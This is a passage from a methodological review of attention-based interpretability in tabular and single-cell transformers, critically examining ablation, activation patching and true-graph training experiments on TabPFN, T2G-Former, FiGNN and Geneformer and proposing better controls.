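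A large drop in accuracy after deleting an edge from a feature graph doesn't show that the edge carried the information needed for the prediction, because the deletion may have disturbed the format of everything else. Comparing an old probe with a retrained one helps separate these explanations. Replacing a message with one from another row also helps, because a real message is more likely to keep the format intact.

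### Selective attention without an effect

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sharp attention pattern is a sign that the model is doing something important, as people are tempted to assume. They studied the attention between features in TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers with three heads each. One of their two simulated tasks has three features and the target $y = ab + c$.

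Two of the heads in the first layer were equally selective, each with a normalised attention entropy of 0.22 (0 means that all the weight goes to one position and 1 means that it is spread evenly). Ablating one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either of the other heads in any layer. Ablating the other had almost no effect, so the attention maps alone could not have shown which of the two the prediction depended on.

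Gupta and colleagues also used activation patching, which works in the opposite direction. They ran the model once on normal inputs and once on corrupted ones, copied one head's result from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measured how much of the normal prediction came back:

$$\text{Restore} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{normal}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

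A value of 1 means full recovery. For the head with the large ablation effect, patching worked best in the seventh layer, while ablation had the largest effect in the first. The two methods can disagree because patching in a result may repair a corrupted run even if a normal run has other ways to get the same information.

On their second task, which has 50 features, patching one head in the last layer gave a value of about −0.26, meaning that copying in the correct result from the normal run moved the prediction further from the normal one. A likely reason is that the copied result didn't fit the corrupted states around it, which is another form of the unnatural-state problem.

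These experiments don't establish edges between features. Each ablation removed a whole head, which mixes several blocks of features. The target in the 50-feature task is also the square of the sum of all features, so every pair matters equally. A better test of a feature graph would use a target that depends on a few known pairs, then compare the effect of cutting attention between the blocks containing those pairs with the effect of cutting it between other blocks.

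### Training table models on the true graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues tested whether tabular models predict better when they can use only true edges. They blocked all other edges from the start of training, so they were comparing separately trained models. The table shows the share of the target's variance that each model explained on the first causal dataset, where the gains were largest.

| Model | 1,000 rows, all edges | 1,000 rows, true edges | 4,000 rows, all edges | 4,000 rows, true edges |
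|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

With 1,000 rows, T2G-Former and INCE gained a lot and FT-Transformer gained a little. With 4,000 rows, the gains were much smaller, as expected if more data helps a model learn which connections to ignore. The other five datasets generally showed the same pattern, with smaller gains and a few reversals.

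FiGNN did not benefit consistently from the true graph. Dubbeldam and colleagues suggest this is because it combines the states of all the input features to make its prediction, while the other three models read the prediction from a node for the target. To test this, they changed T2G-Former to combine all the states too, and it then benefited less from the true graph.

That result suggests a simpler explanation for the gains, which the paper attributes to accurate modelling of the interactions. The gains may come mostly from selecting the right inputs, and the edges between inputs may have contributed little. In a model with a target node, blocking false edges gives the model information about which inputs are directly related to the target. In FiGNN, every input still reaches the prediction, so blocking edges doesn't exclude any input.

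The paper compares the true graph only with the full one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having the right edges and how much from having fewer. One control would block only the target's false edges and leave all edges between inputs open. If the gains stayed the same, the rest of the true graph didn't matter for prediction. A second control would keep the target's true edges and place the remaining ones at random.

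The experiment also can't support the claim that a model uses a graph it learned in ordinary training, because it tested the effect of supplying the correct graph. The graphs these models learned on their own were close to chance. A model can predict well without a supplied graph. Given 1,000 rows of the same dataset and no graph, TabPFN explained 0.720 of the variance, more than any of the four models did with the true edges.

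### Making TabPFN's attention uniform

The clearest evidence that a model uses its attention comes from a test on TabPFNv2. In its tenth layer (layer 9, counting from 0), attention between rows is very sharp, with the largest weight on a single training row averaging 0.925. Biloš and colleagues found that they could approximate the model's predictions by adding up the attention weights on the training rows with each label. If a new patient's row gives 0.9 of its attention to a patient with diabetes and 0.1 to one without, this method gives a probability of 0.9 for diabetes.

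Over 49 datasets, this vote had an accuracy of 0.804, compared with 0.854 for the full model. Its probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. The match was better with two classes than with ten, where later parts of the network seem to contribute more.

They then made the attention in this layer uniform, so that every training row had the same weight. Under the voting account, each new row should then get the most common label, whatever its values. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. This match with a specific prediction is better evidence for the account than the size of the drop alone.

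When one row usually has most of the weight, a uniform map is still very different from what the later layers normally receive. A less disruptive test would move the weight from the most attended row to another row with the same label, which should leave the prediction almost unchanged, and then to a row with a different label, which should reverse it. Biloš and colleagues ran a similar test by changing the model's inputs instead of its attention weights. They changed the labels of the training rows that received the most attention, and this made the predictions worse, as the voting account implies.

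These results don't validate a feature graph from TabPFN, because they concern attention between rows, where an edge would mean that the model uses one patient to predict the outcome of another. The attention between columns, which people would read as feature relations, needs its own test. The voting rule also failed when Biloš and colleagues applied it to TabICLv2. The rule's accuracy was 0.470, even though TabICLv2 predicts about as well as TabPFNv2. Models that predict equally well can therefore use attention differently, so an interpretation of attention that holds for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

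### Removing heads from Geneformer

Kendiukhov used ablation to test whether Geneformer depends on the attention heads that best match known gene regulation. He ranked all 324 heads (18 in each of 18 layers) by how well their attention recovered the regulatory links in TRRUST. He then removed the best ones and measured how well the remaining model's attention edges predicted which genes respond to an intervention.

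| What was removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Top 20 heads | 0.703 |
| Top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| All heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |
| Feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |

Removing up to 50 "regulatory" heads changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, while removing 20 random ones lowered it by 0.007. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random heads and that the signal is spread across the whole network.

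The last two rows of the table are suspicious because they show no change. The main text doesn't state which layer the edge scores came from after each ablation, but 0.704 is also the score of layer 13, the study's primary layer, in the earlier tests. If the scores came from layer 13, neither layer 14 nor the feed-forward part of layer 13 could affect them, because the network computes both after layer 13's attention. The scores would then have stayed the same even if these parts were essential to Geneformer's output.

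The same problem could explain why random heads seemed to matter more. Layers 0 to 12 contain 234 of the 324 heads, so about 14 of 20 random heads would come before layer 13 and could change that layer's attention. The heads that best match TRRUST are more likely to be in late layers, where the study found most of the regulatory signal, so many of them may have come too late to affect the score. A fair control would choose random heads from the same layers as the regulatory ones.

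All six interventions that Kendiukhov examined altered the model's internal states, and removing the regulatory heads changed its output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. He takes this as proof that the ablations worked. But a change in the final output doesn't show that the ablation could affect attention in an earlier layer. The check needs to show that the removed part can affect the quantity being measured.

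The 23-fold difference also suggests that these heads matter, since Geneformer's output depended much more on them than on random heads. Part of the difference may arise because late heads are closer to the output. The AUROC in the table instead measures how well attention edges still predict the results of a laboratory experiment, so it could stay constant while the model's own predictions became much worse.

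To test whether Geneformer uses the edges in its graph, one could hide a target gene, remove only the attention from that gene to a known regulator, and measure how much worse the model predicts the hidden gene. One would then repeat the deletion with genes that have similar expression and attention weights but no known link to the target. If removing attention to the regulator hurt the prediction no more than removing attention to the matched genes, even when several regulators were tested together, that would be good reason to doubt that the model uses those edges.
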